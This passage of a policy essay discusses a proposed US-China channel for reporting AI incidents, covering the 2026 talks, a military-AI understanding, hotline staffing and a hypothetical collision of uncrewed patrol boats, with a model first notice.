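Even fully staffed, the channel would not monitor any agents. Officials can report only what a company, carrier or navy has already noticed and passed on to them. If the shipping company never found the planted instruction, officials would not know to use the channel.

It isn't clear whether the talks planned for November took place. China said the next exchange would be "in November" and the White House said "by November", but the governments had not announced a date by November 17, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government's account appears to describe that meeting as a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump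 told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" without getting into a definition.

The day after the meeting, Bessent described an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes one version in which humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and another in which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". For the patrol boats, a warning shot is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so the first version would require human involvement and the second might not.

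China's public account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding goes further than the 2024 one between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it rests mainly on one American official's description, so a navy could not use it to prove that the other side had broken a promise.

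### Whether AI needs its own line

China and the United States already have a leaders' hotline, set up in 1998, and a military phone link, added in 2008. Ruhl would accept an explicit agreement to use these links to discuss AI incidents, but argues that a dedicated channel could also cover civilian systems. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants China to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another, a third country's AI starts buying up assets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments have minutes to respond together.

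Those calls should probably go to different people. A general can explain a drone but may know nothing about a company's model, while the staff of an AI desk could read a log and find out which company to call. Ruhl also suggests adding advance notice of large training runs and new AI-enabled weapons, similar to the missile launch notices in the 1971 agreement. Routine notices would keep the desks in use between emergencies, though neither military is likely to announce its newest weapons.

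A separate line creates a risk that neither of the two desks involved will handle an incident. The AI dialogue began in trade talks, and the US Treasury has led on the incident channel, while the military memorandum is a separate project. If an AI-controlled patrol boat rammed another, each desk might assume that the other was handling it. Governments could prevent this by having whichever desk hears of the incident first send the notice, then tell the other desk in its own government.

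Unanswered calls are a more serious worry. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing reportedly spent about 12 hours trying to reach someone in authority. Ruhl writes that China also ignored crisis lines during the dispute over its balloon in 2023. Chinese officers may be unable to say anything until the party leadership has decided on a position. Each side could therefore have a duty officer confirm within five minutes that a notice had arrived, without commenting on it. A daily test message would show that someone was at the desk. Operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every hour.

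In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren think that regular meetings with a narrow scope would help, modeled on a 1998 US-China agreement on military encounters at sea. That agreement has a mixed record. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The people who answer the line between the governments should therefore keep working even when meetings are suspended.

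Even an answered call may not reassure anyone. A government that had deliberately sent a cyber agent into a power grid could use the channel to call it a malfunction. That explanation might be true once, but probably not if the government kept giving it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria a technical fault could look like an attack, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns that distrust could hold back cooperation. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Ruhl describes one success, in 2020, when the top US general used the military link to tell a worried Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming.

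Either side could also use the channel to gather intelligence. Former US officials present this as a benefit in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), arguing that AI talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this argument too. A state might send a false alarm to see how quickly the other side finds the affected agent, or ask many small questions to map its defenses. Limiting the number of urgent questions would help, as long as the limit never applied to warnings. These risks seem manageable if the channel carries only a few facts about an event, but they would grow if it also carried model designs or details of security flaws.

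### The patrol boats in seconds and hours

Suppose the two uncrewed patrol boats are 2,000 meters apart and approaching head-on at 30 knots each. One turns slightly to avoid the other, the other turns to the same side, and their software keeps repeating the mistake. The turns are so slight that the gap still closes at about 31 meters per second. The official response times below are invented, but real officials have taken longer. After the 2023 drone collision over the Black Sea, the two defense ministers spoke the next day.

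| Time | At sea | Ashore |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The boats are 2,000 meters apart and turn the same way | Nothing looks unusual |
| 09:00:05 | Each has changed course several times in response to the other | Software at both headquarters raises an alarm |
| 09:00:35 | They are about 920 meters apart | A duty officer on each side opens the video |
| 09:01:05 | They collide | One officer has just sent an order to stop |
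| 09:05 | One boat drifts without a radio link as others approach from both fleets | The officers call their regional commands |
| 10:00 | The other boats are circling the wreck | The commands brief their capitals |
| 12:00 | A second collision could already have happened | The first notice reaches the other government |
| 18:00 | | A reply arrives |

A boat that reconsiders its course once a second makes 65 decisions before the collision. The other boats could each make more than 7,000 between 10:00 and noon, while both governments are still deciding what to write. A hotline can't help in the first minute, so the navies have to agree beforehand on what the boats will do on their own.

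They might start with the boats' speed. At 30 knots each, the boats cover the last 1,000 meters between them in 32 seconds. If both had already slowed to 5 knots, they would take more than three minutes, enough time for a duty officer to look at the video and give an order. Under the ordinary collision rules, two powered vessels that meet head-on must each turn to starboard, and the boats' software should give that rule priority over anything it has learned about the rival's behavior.

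The navies could adapt their signals from the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the United States, China and 19 other countries adopted in 2014. The code is voluntary and was written for crewed ships, but it includes short signals for an intended turn. After a collision, the other boats should move away automatically and return only when a person on each side agrees. No boat should be able to fire without a signal from shore. The navies should also agree on who may recover a damaged boat, since each will want to keep the other from examining its software.

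The first notice needs advance approval as well. A regional commander who has to clear every word with the capital can't meet a ten-minute limit. The two governments could agree on a form that admits only basic facts, so that sending it doesn't count as accepting blame:

> Our uncrewed boat 14 collided with one of your boats at 09:01 UTC. We do not yet know why. Our other boats have moved away and cannot fire without an order from shore. Is your boat under your control? We will send our next message by 09:40.

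The commander could send this at 09:11, almost three hours earlier than in the table. The boat's number would apply only to this encounter. Both navies would preserve their radar tracks and the boats' logs, and technical staff could compare the tracks within days.

A navy might still reject the rules for the boats because a rival could exploit them. If American boats always slow down and turn right at 1,000 meters, a Chinese crew could force one out of disputed water by sailing toward it. The navies could count repeated approaches like this as incidents and raise them at a yearly meeting, as American and Soviet officers did with aggressive maneuvers, but the crew could keep forcing boats out until then.
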